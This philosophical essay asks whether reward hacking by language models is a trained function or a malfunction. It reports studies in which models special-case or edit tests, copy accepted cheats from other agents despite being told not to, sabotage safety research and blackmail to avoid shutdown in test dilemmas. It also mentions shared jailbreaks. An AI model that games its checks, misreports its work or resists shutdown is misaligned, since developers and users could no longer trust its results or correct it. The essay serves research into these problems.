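A model can also pick up a hack from examples before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer, so it can pass the test without solving the puzzle. The researchers could check exactly whether the model had solved the puzzle, but they did not use this check in the reward.

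They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then had models imitate about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every answer that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, and 1.2 percent of these were hacks.

After the imitation stage, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate sharply in several. Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't learned to hack from reward alone, reached 96 percent in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples, its rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

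Qwen2.5-7B first copied this hack from examples, and reward then made it common. On a selected-effects theory, the hack had no function while the model was only imitating it, but had acquired one by the end of training. The examples still influenced the hack's form. Qwen2.5-7B almost always tampered with the test, whereas a smaller model that had discovered hacking through reward alone always altered the problem.

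Reward hacking also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3 percent in the original model to 38 percent after both stages of training. These count as generalized hacks because they hard-coded answers, a different trick from the one that training had rewarded. The figures depend on an AI judge, which agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers.

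How far a hack generalizes seems to vary between families of models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacks from one problem to another, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models do so more readily. But Khalifa and colleagues saw Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on HumanEval rise from 3 to 17 percent during reinforcement learning on the puzzle. If both groups are right, similar rewards can give a function to a broad disposition to hack in one model and to a narrow one in another.

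A written description of a hack can have a similar effect to an example of one. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on about 70,000 invented documents that described three hacks. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned these hacks 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. Without hints, the trained models hacked very rarely, while the original models never did.

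The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to tasks on which the hacks worked. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Documents can apparently raise a hack's starting probability slightly above zero, so that the model sometimes tries the hack in training and is rewarded for it. The GPT-OSS results show that knowing about a hack is not enough for a model to learn to use it.

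A habit can pass from one commercial model to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) describes how versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Training made these answers more common, and OpenAI then used some of them to train new models. The later models therefore mentioned goblins partly because earlier mentions had scored well. This comes close to meeting Millikan's requirement that a thing with a function be a copy of earlier successful ones.

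### The same hack under a different instruction

Golechha and colleagues were reproducing a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. In that study, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models knowledge of hacks through prompts or documents, then trained them by reinforcement learning on Anthropic's own coding tasks. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack drastically increased other misbehaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

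Training reinforced the hacks in this study, and the sabotage generalized from them. It has no function of its own, because no earlier sabotage had earned reward. Golechha and colleagues found the same kind of generalization in open models, but much less consistently, so the result may depend on details of the model and its training.

Anthropic's researchers had more success with a method called inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Even if the grader keeps rewarding the same hacks, the model now has permission to use them and is less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

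Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, isolated the effect of the instruction by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same programs, all of which hard-coded the answer to a test. For one copy, they added an instruction to each request asking for code that would work only on the given test. When both copies later received ordinary requests, the copy trained with the instruction hacked less and wrote more correct programs. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse. In four comparisons across different tasks, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection against learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

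This was supervised training, so the model's own attempts earned no reward, and on a strict selected-effects theory, the hack has no function in either copy. But suppose reinforcement learning produced the same contrast. Two models make the same hacks and get the same rewards during training, but only one has instructions that allow hacking. Afterwards, one model hacks on ordinary requests and the other mostly doesn't. The hack spread in both models by raising measured reward, so it seems to have the same function in both. Knowing that function would therefore not tell us when a model will use the hack.

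One reply is that training favoured a disposition to special-case tests in the first model and a disposition to special-case tests when allowed to in the second. Every rewarded hack in the second model followed permission, so permission would be among the normal conditions in Millikan's sense, and an unprompted hack would fall outside them. This seems right, and it means developers can narrow the disposition that acquires a function without changing the reward. The hack might also get a derived function from the model's general tendency to follow instructions.

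There is some evidence that inoculation leaves a conditional disposition in place. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code while instructing them to be malicious. The models behaved well by default, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

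The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Golechha and colleagues trained an Olmo model under six different instructions, and it learned to hack under all of them, soonest when asked to hack and latest when told not to. On two of their tests, misbehaviour was highest with the inoculation prompts, contrary to what Anthropic's result suggests. But they ran each version only once, and they call their results less clear than Anthropic's.

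*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which the method only partly protected against hacking in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has nonetheless used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the effect to training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content. If they are right, permission explains only part of the effect, because a model can learn to associate a behaviour with whatever words usually accompanied it.

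### Hacking by finished models

Most published rates of reward hacking come from models that have already finished training. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the tasks. When METR asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users didn't want them.

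Instructions made little difference in METR's tests. The hacking rate was 80 percent with the original prompt, 80 percent when the prompt said "Please do not cheat", 70 percent when it said not to reward hack, and 95 percent when it asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Rogero also collects several figures from 2026. One is from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Another is from the code editor company Cursor, which used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The most recent are from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), in which agents had explicit instructions not to cheat.

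| Date | Model | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Frontier models | Hacking under five different prompts | 70–95% |
| February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts to hack on an early version of one set of tasks | About 80% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Successful solutions that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone | Cheating on problems with a faulty test | 7% |
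| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, shown a teammate's accepted cheat | Cheating on problems with a faulty test | 0% |

These rates don't form a trend, because the tasks and the definitions of hacking differ. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on METR's main set of software tasks. Rogero finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more.

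We can't tell from any of these rates whether a hack was rewarded in training or arose in some other way. A model that disavows cheating may still have a habit of cheating that was rewarded in training, since a behaviour's function doesn't depend on what the model says about it.

Rogero describes a case in which OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026 while their training continued. There is reason to suspect reinforcement here, because if the exploits raised the models' scores, training would have strengthened the tendency behind them. To confirm this, researchers would need to know how often the models used the exploits at successive checkpoints and what reward they received.

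### Hacks learned from other agents

Vaid's 17 main experiments show that a model can start cheating without further training. All were preregistered, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

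Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, which labelled each one as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. The models' weights stayed the same throughout.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy cheats from the record because it acts as permission or because it supplies a method that works. In support of the first explanation, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions merely stated that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Copying also fell from 96 to 68 percent when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68 percent is still high, and most agents also copied cheats that were labelled as rejected in the record, which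 suggests that the method mattered too.

Because the weights didn't change, the new cheating can't have acquired a function from training, but it may express a disposition that training favoured earlier. The 30 agents that cheated after reading one sentence had no example to copy, so they must have produced the hack themselves. Perhaps training had rewarded similar hacks and the sentence triggered the habit, much as a prompt can bring back an inoculated trait. Or perhaps training had favoured a general tendency to do whatever the system accepts, which would give the cheat a derived function. Vaid's experiments can't show which explanation is right, because they begin with finished models.

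The cheats could instead get a function from selection among the agents. Agents copied a cheat more often if the system had accepted it, so acceptance helps explain why the cheats spread. In the first experiment, all the cheating agents wrote their own code, which suggests that agents copied the method rather than the code itself.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the programs of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. The rate was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. These programs had no labels, so acceptance by the system can't explain the spread, though passing the tests might.

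Any function that arose in this way was probably short-lived. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so the habit depended mostly on what was still in the conversation.

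*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games. Models that had already hacked were substantially more likely to hack again. This could just mean that some models are more inclined to hack than others, a problem that Vaid's controlled comparisons avoid.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheats have also spread without anyone planting them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the checker, and a shared library automatically stored every accepted proof. Other agents then found the false proofs while looking for good techniques. This case is closer to selection than most of Vaid's experiments, because the library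 kept only accepted proofs for others to copy.

The spread of reward hacks between agents is easy to overestimate. In one incident, OpenAI's agents shared exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of the apparent spread may therefore have been agents with the same inclination gathering in one place.

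### Training on the designers' standard

Developers can also train a model on their own standard for its behavior. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes how they should behave and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. They tested the models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

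Examples of good conduct reduced misbehaviour more when they included reasons. When the researchers trained a model on cases in which an AI resisted temptations similar to those in the tests, the model's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in these cases also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour just as much.

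These experiments concern good behaviour rather than hacks, but they raise the same questions about origin. Training on the documents did not reward anything the model had done, and the model had not practised the situation in the blackmail test, so its improvement there was a generalization. On a strict selected-effects theory, the good behaviour therefore has no function at this stage, even though the designers meant the documents to produce it.

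Later reinforcement learning could give behaviour that fits the constitution a function. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller model on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The benefits of the documents persisted, and alignment continued to improve. If behaviour that fits the constitution becomes more common because it earns reward, it can acquire the function of earning that reward. Whether it also has the function of following the constitution depends on how closely the reward matches what the constitution asks for.

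The documents don't cancel the effect of a bad reward. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to hack in environments that encourage it. If a coding model were trained on thousands of documents about honest programming and then got its highest rewards by special-casing tests, special-casing would still acquire the function of raising measured reward.

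## Functions that come from designers' and users' intentions

A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone made it for that. We can tell that one with a bent screw is defective without knowing how earlier corkscrews fared. People also make language models for a purpose, so a model's function may come from its makers' intentions rather than its training history. If developers made a coding model to write working programs, it malfunctions when it special-cases the tests, however often training rewarded it for doing so.

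*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists several rivals to this view, intentionalism, including users' practices, causal roles and histories of selection as other possible sources of an artefact's function. But even Neander, who defines the functions of organs by natural selection, is an intentionalist about artefacts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she thinks birds' wings needed a long history of reproduction to get their function, whereas a designer gives an artefact its function at once by selecting it for some effect. The designer need only believe or hope that it will have that effect.

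Philosophers usually define an artefact as an object that someone intentionally made for a purpose. The definition excludes by-products, such as the shavings a woodcarver leaves on the floor. A trained model fits the definition, but a reward hack is more like the shavings. Developers produce it unintentionally while making the model, so for an intentionalist it has no function of its own.

### Baker's definition of malfunction

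Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, holds that technical artefacts have intended functions by definition and are therefore always liable to malfunction. By her definition, an event is a malfunction of an artefact if and only if

- it is a failure to perform the artefact's intended function, which must be physically possible to perform, and
- it happens when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, in conditions its designers meant it for.

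Because of the requirement of physical possibility, Baker would not say that perpetual motion machines malfunctioned, although inventors built them to run for ever and they all stopped. She treats an amulet that fails to harm its owner's enemies the same way. Under the requirements about the operator and the conditions, a computer does not malfunction when it does nothing useful for a two-year-old, nor does a car that won't start because it has no petrol.

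Suppose a customer asks the coding model for a program that sorts addresses, and the model returns a program that recognises the customer's three tests and prints stored answers. By Baker's definition the model has malfunctioned, because sorting addresses is possible, the customer knows how to ask, and the developers meant the model for requests like this one.

Faulty tests make it harder to judge whether an agent malfunctioned. In Vaid's experiments, no program could both be correct and pass every test, so an agent that failed to write one did not malfunction. But the agents could have reported the problem, as their instructions required, so cheating instead was a failure.

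The requirement about the operator matters most for training. During training, nobody is trying to get a working program out of the model. The training program runs it on practice problems only to compute a reward. Even if developers count as using the model then, they are using it to make a better model. By Baker's definition, then, a hack is a malfunction when a customer receives it but not during training. Selected-effects theorists would agree about training, because there the hack does what reward favoured. They would disagree about the customer, because on their view the hack is only happening outside the conditions in which it succeeds.

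Baker's definition seems too broad because it would count every failure on a solvable problem as a malfunction, and the coding model's general solutions often fail. Few people would say that a chess program malfunctions whenever it loses a game it could have won. Baker calls the definition an initial attempt, and one could amend it by describing the intended function as solving a reasonable share of the problems. But a model that special-cased one attempt in a hundred might still solve that share. Its hacks would then be malfunctions only if the developers also intended it never to pass off a fake solution as a real one, which they usually do.

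Baker also describes several causes of malfunction. A locksmith may choose metal that is too soft for a key, a builder may put too much sand in the mortar, and damage during launch destroyed the space shuttle *Columbia*. Another cause is defective design, as in the Ford Pinto, whose petrol tank could explode in a collision. A reward hack is most like the Pinto's design defect, though philosophers dispute whether software can malfunction at all.

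She adds that no arrangement of particles is a malfunction in itself. The laws of physics applied to *Columbia* equally before and after it broke up, and its destruction was a malfunction only because people had built it to fly. She still considers the malfunction real, even though it depended on people's purposes. An engineer who inspected only a model's weights therefore couldn't tell whether it was malfunctioning, because they would also need to know what people wanted the model for. The selected-effects theory also implies that the weights aren't enough, but under that theory the engineer would need the training record instead.

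### Use plans

A designer's intention isn't enough to give an object a function, because functions would then be too easy to create. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The intention doesn't make the result a spacecraft. Houkes and Vermaas, in *Technical Functions*, defend the ICE theory (intention, causal role and evolution), which avoids counting such an object as a spacecraft by requiring good reasons as well as intentions.

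Their basic notion is a use plan, a series of considered actions towards a goal, at least one of which involves handling the artefact. For the coding model, the plan might be to describe a problem, supply the relevant files, ask for a program and run it on one's own data. As De Ridder presents the theory, a person justifiably ascribes the function of doing F to an artefact, relative to a use plan, if and only if these conditions hold:

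- *Intention.* The person believes that the artefact can do F when someone follows the plan, and that the plan's success would be partly due to this.
- *Causal role.* The person can justify both beliefs.
- *Evolution.* The people who developed the plan deliberately selected the artefact for its capacity to do F, and communicated the plan to others.

"Evolution" here refers to people passing the plan on, not to natural selection. What counts as a justification depends on the person. A new user may rely on the label or a friend's word, while an engineer will typically have a technical explanation and results from prototype tests.

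On this theory, whether people are justified in ascribing a function always depends on a plan. Houkes and Vermaas, in *Produced to Use*, go further and characterise artefacts by their place in use plans instead of by their functions. The same behaviour can then be a success under one plan and a failure under another. Deng and colleagues planted loopholes in their grading to study how hacking begins. Under that plan, a model that hacked was doing what they needed, and they would have learned little about when hacking starts from one that never hacked.

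Malfunction causes a problem for the theory. De Ridder imagines that a practical joker has removed the microphone from his phone. Until he finds out, he reasonably believes that the phone can carry his voice, so he can still ascribe that function to it. Once he finds out, the first condition fails because he no longer believes this. Yet the phone is still for talking to people, which is why he would have it repaired. De Ridder therefore changes the condition to require that the artefact has *or should have* the capacity. An artefact should have a capacity if it would have had that capacity without some interference, or if the designers' communications imply that it ought to.

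If a model has special-cased every problem since its release, only its designers' communications can provide grounds for calling it defective. Nobody removed a working part, and the model may never have been able to write a general solution. But if its developer advertised it as a tool for writing working programs, customers can say that it should be able to write them.

The matchstick designer could advertise too. De Ridder excludes such cases by assuming that designers are competent, meaning rational, skilful and with good reasons for their beliefs. The developer's evidence then determines whether the model is a broken coding tool or was never a coding tool. A developer who judged Codex's table of stored outputs in SpecBench by its visible score alone would have had some reason to believe that the program worked, but not a good one, because test-gaming is well known. *Assigning functions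 to medical technologies* questions whether the ICE theory's standard of evidence is adequate for drugs and medical devices. The same doubt is reasonable for models rewarded in training for doing well on tests.

### Preston's case against designers' intentions

In a chapter of *Doing Things with Things*, Preston grants that there would be no artefacts without people who have intentions, but she denies that a designer's intention is enough to give an artefact its function.

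Her argument depends on the difference between a proper function and what she calls a system function, a purpose that a thing happens to serve in some larger arrangement. Brewers make beer for people to drink, but some gardeners pour it into saucers to trap slugs. Trapping slugs is only a system function of the beer, in Cummins's sense, so beer isn't defective if slugs ignore it.

Intentionalists find it hard to explain this difference. If intentions create functions, the gardener's intention should count as much as the brewer's. Neander accepts that a woman who drives in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel that function immediately. It seems to follow that if the heel snaps, the shoe has malfunctioned as a hammer, which is hard to believe. Giving priority to designers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the roles of designer, maker and user overlap. Someone who files down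 a key to cut things with is both using the key and redesigning it, and cooks constantly alter the recipes they follow.

Preston prefers the part of Millikan's theory that relies on copying. People make spoons because earlier spoons stirred and carried food, so those are a spoon's proper functions. People copy spoons intentionally, but she argues that spoons would have the same functions if robots without intentions had made and copied them for the same reason. She also points out, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that people form the intention to make plates only in cultures that have plates, so purposes and functions develop together and neither comes first. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, also calls the idea that function depends on the maker's intentions fatally flawed.

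Intentionalists can point to prototypes. The first can opener of a completely new design has no ancestors, so copying can't have given it a function, and if it doesn't work, it has no system function either. Yet it seems obvious that it is supposed to open cans. Millikan's full theory allows for this, because the can opener gets a derived proper function from its designer's intention. Preston leaves out that part of the theory, and so has to accept that some failed prototypes have no function.

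Fertility talismans are an even harder case for her. People have copied them for centuries, but no talisman ever made anyone fertile, so past success can't explain the copying. Yet it is hard to deny that they are for ensuring fertility.

The disagreement about beer is smaller than it looks. Preston says that beer would acquire the proper function of baiting slugs if breweries made and sold it for that purpose and gardeners regularly bought it. De Ridder similarly says that users can create a new function once their use is widespread and standard. In his example, a driver's car reliably sends a child to sleep. If it fails to one night, the driver may feel that it ought to have worked, but has a much weaker claim to that than when the engine won't start, because nobody designed or sold the car to get children to sleep.

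Preston seems right that a private intention is not enough to give something a function. But prototypes matter more in AI than in cutlery, because developers often build systems to do things that no earlier system could do. Suppose the first coding model ever sold had special-cased every problem. Its customers would reasonably have said that it malfunctioned, but on Preston's view it could not have, because it had no successful ancestors and played no useful role.

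### Functions for parts that nobody designed

Nobody chooses the weights of a neural network the way somebody chose the shape of the corkscrew. Machine learning produces algorithms by automated optimization, and often even their developers can't understand them. Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, argues that people therefore can't ascribe functions to such models under the ICE theory, the leading account based on design. If he is right, a coding model has no function by that theory, so special-casing the tests can't be a failure to perform it.

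Hurshman had already proposed a different theory in *Artifacts and intervention* (2023). In that theory, an artefact's function consists of the effects that help its kind to persist, whether or not anyone designed them.

His conclusion about the ICE theory seems too strong for whole models. Developers believe that their model can write programs, choose one version partly for that ability, and publish instructions for using it. Their justification is weaker because they can't explain how the model works and have to rely on test results. But doctors can learn from trials that a drug works before anyone knows how, so good results can sometimes be enough. Still, the developers' justification is only as good as their tests, and when a model reward hacks, the test results are misleading.

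Parts of a network are a harder case. *The physical connection* (2006) finds that the ICE theory can account for engineers' view that components have their functions because of their physical structure. But an engineer who puts a valve in a steam engine has beliefs about what it will do, while developers have no such beliefs about most parts of a network.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, attributes to Hurshman the argument that the parts therefore lack functions derived from intentions, and offers a reply. It defines two kinds of "deployment function":

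- An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A part of the system has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the whole system.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. Its parts get their functions from what they contribute to the answers, even if nobody knows about those parts.

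The abstract's main example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. According to the abstract, the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates. This is persuasive, since it would be strange if the minerals had acquired their function only when modern scientists examined them.

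#### A circuit that detects test files

Suppose researchers find a circuit, a connected group of parts that does one job, that activates whenever the coding model's input includes test files. In a model that only special-cases, the circuit helps the model find and store the expected answers. This contributes nothing to writing working programs, so relative to that purpose the circuit has no deployment function and can't malfunction. It may still have a selected-effects function, because reward strengthened it for helping to pass tests.

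In an honest model, the same circuit might help by using the tests to determine the output format. It would then have the deployment function of detecting test files. If it activated on an ordinary file, it would misrepresent that file as a test, which would be a malfunction.

A model that sometimes solves problems and sometimes special-cases might use the circuit for both. The circuit would then be performing its deployment function even during a hack, and the fault would lie elsewhere, perhaps in whatever leads the model to take the shortcut. This matters to an engineer because removing the circuit would also make the model worse at solving problems.

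But the definition seems to share a weakness with Cummins's causal-role functions. A part that stops doing F no longer contributes *by doing F*, so it loses its function instead of failing to perform it. The abstract's answer is that the whole system is supposed to behave in a certain way, so a part that doesn't make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning.

The word "characteristic" matters here. We can compare a bad batch of concrete with good batches, and a circuit's behaviour on one input with its behaviour on others. But in a model that has never solved a problem, no part has ever contributed to solving one, so the model as a whole would be malfunctioning without any of its parts malfunctioning. To say that one of its parts was supposed to help, we would need to look at what similar parts did in other models or earlier versions. That would bring back some of the history the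 account was meant to avoid, though not necessarily a history of training.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) contains a related dispute about what a network's output means. One character argues that when SkinVision, an app that assesses moles, prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", the programmer is really speaking, because she chose the words that doctors see. But training also made SkinVision a medical detector rather than, say, a legal one. Usually the label matches what the network learned to detect in training. Suppose, though, that most of the malignant moles in the training photographs had a ruler beside them, and the network learned to respond to rulers. The programmer's label would still be about cancer, and by that standard the network would be wrong about every harmless mole with a ruler next to it.

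### When designers, deployers and users disagree

The definition of a deployment function mentions people who design, deploy or use a system, and these people may want different things from it.

| Who | What they want from the coding model | Does special-casing the tests provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Programs that work on any input | No |
| A company that builds the model into its product | As many tasks as possible marked complete | Yes, until customers complain |
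| A student with an automatically graded assignment | Full marks | Yes, if the student has the grader's tests |

If all these purposes count, the model has several functions, and the same hack is a malfunction by the developer's standard and a success by the student's. This is coherent, but it means we can't tell from intentionalism alone whether a reward hacker is working properly.

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* discusses a program that monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are unclear, the program may overestimate the risk that the patient will self-harm. This is a measurement error, but it makes sense if the designers want to encourage people to seek help. Popa holds that the goals of AI systems come from people, and that any goals a system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve these. When the program fails, the designers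 and programmers may be responsible, and possibly also the clinicians who decided that it suited the patient. A patient who wanted an accurate assessment could complain about the program even when it did what its designers intended.

One way to settle such conflicts is to give the designer priority. De Ridder holds that a competent designer objectively determines an artefact's proper function. But designers can have private aims. Suppose a developer mainly wants its model to top the public rankings and impress investors, but sells it as a programmer's assistant. If the private aim determined the function, a model that gamed the ranking tests would be working properly, and customers would have no grounds for calling it defective.

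According to De Ridder, users are entitled to say that a car ought to start because competent designers communicate what their products are for, and because law and custom hold designers to it. This suggests a better rule, that the purpose that counts is the one the developer offers and users rely on. The developer's private wish to top the rankings doesn't count, and neither does the student's wish to fool the grader. A student whose fake solution fails therefore has no complaint against the developer.

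The ICE theory is more permissive, because anyone can develop a use plan and communicate it. Suppose people share a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, and have good evidence that it works. They have selected the model for its capacity to produce forbidden material and told others how to obtain that material. Producing it is then one of the model's functions relative to their plan. This conclusion is tolerable only because the theory makes functions relative to plans and leaves open which plans a developer should support.

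### Whether a reward function expresses an intention

A reward function is not necessarily an exact statement of what developers want, even though they choose it and training follows it to the letter. If it were, special-casing the tests would be what they intended, and intentionalists would agree with selected-effects theorists that the hack was not a malfunction.

Usually, though, a reward function is better understood as a tool. Developers reward passing tests because they expect this to produce a model that can solve problems. The reward function has its own use plan, which is to run the model's attempts, score them and adjust the weights. Relative to that plan, its function is to help produce a capable model. When training produces a reward hacker instead, both the reward function and the model have failed to do what developers chose them for.

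We can test whether a high score is the developers' actual goal by asking whether they would be satisfied with it however the model obtained it. Most would not. If they saw Codex's table of stored outputs, they would improve the tests, which shows that the score was only a means. But someone entering a contest decided only by visible tests might be delighted with the table. The reward function does express that person's goal, so a model that special-cases the tests is performing its intended function.

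Millikan's theory supports treating the reward as a tool in the usual case. As Preston explains it, desires have the direct proper function of getting themselves fulfilled, and what people make to fulfil a desire gets a derived function from it. Similarly, a spark gets its function of starting combustion from the spark plug. The developers' desire for a good programmer can therefore give the trained model the derived function of solving problems, while its habit of special-casing may have the direct function of passing tests, because reward strengthened it. When the model hacks, the habit performs its own function and prevents the model from performing the one its developers gave it. Someone who accepts Millikan's theory therefore needn't choose between training history and intentions as the only source of functions.

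Developers sometimes reward hacks knowingly, as in inoculation prompting, where they permit and expect the hacks but want good behaviour afterwards. A developer who leaves a known loophole in place because better tests would cost too much also foresees hacks without intending them. Rewarding the hack does not make it the model's intended function in either case.

Intentions can also be too vague to determine a model's function. A developer who says "make the tests pass" may never have considered the difference between passing tests and solving problems. Written statements such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models help, but no document covers every case. If a customer's tests contradict their description of the program, the developers may have had no intention about which the model should follow. A model that followed the tests would then be neither performing its intended function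 nor failing to, much as the frog's history may not determine what its detector is for.

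## Malfunction and bad design in software

An engineer might blame the reward hacking on the developers' design and say that the model is neither working properly nor malfunctioning. The model does exactly what its weights make it do, and so does every other copy.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software faults are generally faults of design rather than malfunctions. They distinguish a type, such as a particular model of pen, from its tokens, the individual pens. If a type of ballpoint writes badly on most kinds of paper, nothing has gone wrong with any one pen. They would be reluctant to say that such a pen functions properly, but they would not say that it malfunctions.

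### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of malfunction. In one, *dysfunction*, a token is less reliable or effective in performing its function than one can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with missing teeth that occasionally fails to start the car is unreliable, and a cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks is ineffective. A single failure isn't enough, since a perfectly good missile can miss its target. Unlike Baker's, this definition therefore doesn't count every failure on a solvable problem as a malfunction.

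A thing *misfunctions* if it can do its job but has a harmful and avoidable side effect. For example, some Olympus cameras took good pictures but could overheat and burn the photographer. Floridi and colleagues do not count this as dysfunction, because they treat safety as a constraint on how the camera performs its function. They argue that if the function included not burning anyone, its definition would never be complete, because it would also have to exclude smoke, bad smells and every other possible nuisance.

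The coding model can fail in either way. It is dysfunctional if it gives the customer a table of stored answers instead of a working program and people could justifiably expect better. It misfunctions if it writes a correct program but also weakens the customer's test file, so that later errors will go unnoticed.

Whether a side effect is avoidable depends on the alternatives. Petrol cars pollute, but people don't usually call this a malfunction, because comparable cars without exhaust fumes have not been readily available. Floridi and colleagues expect that attitude to change as cleaner cars become common. Reward hacking would be like exhaust fumes if every capable coding model did it, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, so the cheating was avoidable at least on those problems.

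### Why identical copies cannot be faulty

Floridi and colleagues treat each copy of a program as a token of the same software type. A copy dysfunctions only if it performs worse than one can expect of its type. They conclude that no copy can dysfunction, because all copies carry out the same instructions and none can be less reliable than the rest unless the hardware is at fault.

They argue that a single copy can't misfunction either. In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used the name of a file that Windows needed to start, and thousands of computers could no longer start. Every copy of the update had this fault, so there was no normal copy to compare a faulty one with.

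A software *type* can misfunction, but only by comparison with similar types. Suppose one word processor restarts whenever a user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while another handles this without trouble. Both belong to the broader type of word processors, so we can compare them and say that the first misfunctions. Floridi and colleagues doubt that even this is a genuine malfunction, because such misfunctions always come from an error in the design or specification.

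Much of this argument applies to trained models. Given the same input and settings, copies of a model assign practically the same probabilities to each possible answer, though random sampling may lead them to give different answers. If the model has learned to special-case tests, all its copies share that tendency, so comparing them won't reveal a faulty one.

The argument is less convincing about what the copies are supposed to do. Floridi and colleagues imagine a programmer who means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but accidentally writes one that adds them. They hold that we should judge its copies as adding programs and blame the programmer. But if we judged the word processor that way, restarting would simply be one of the things it does. They avoid that result by comparing the word processor with others. We could equally compare the adding program with other programs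 sold for multiplication, and it would do very badly.

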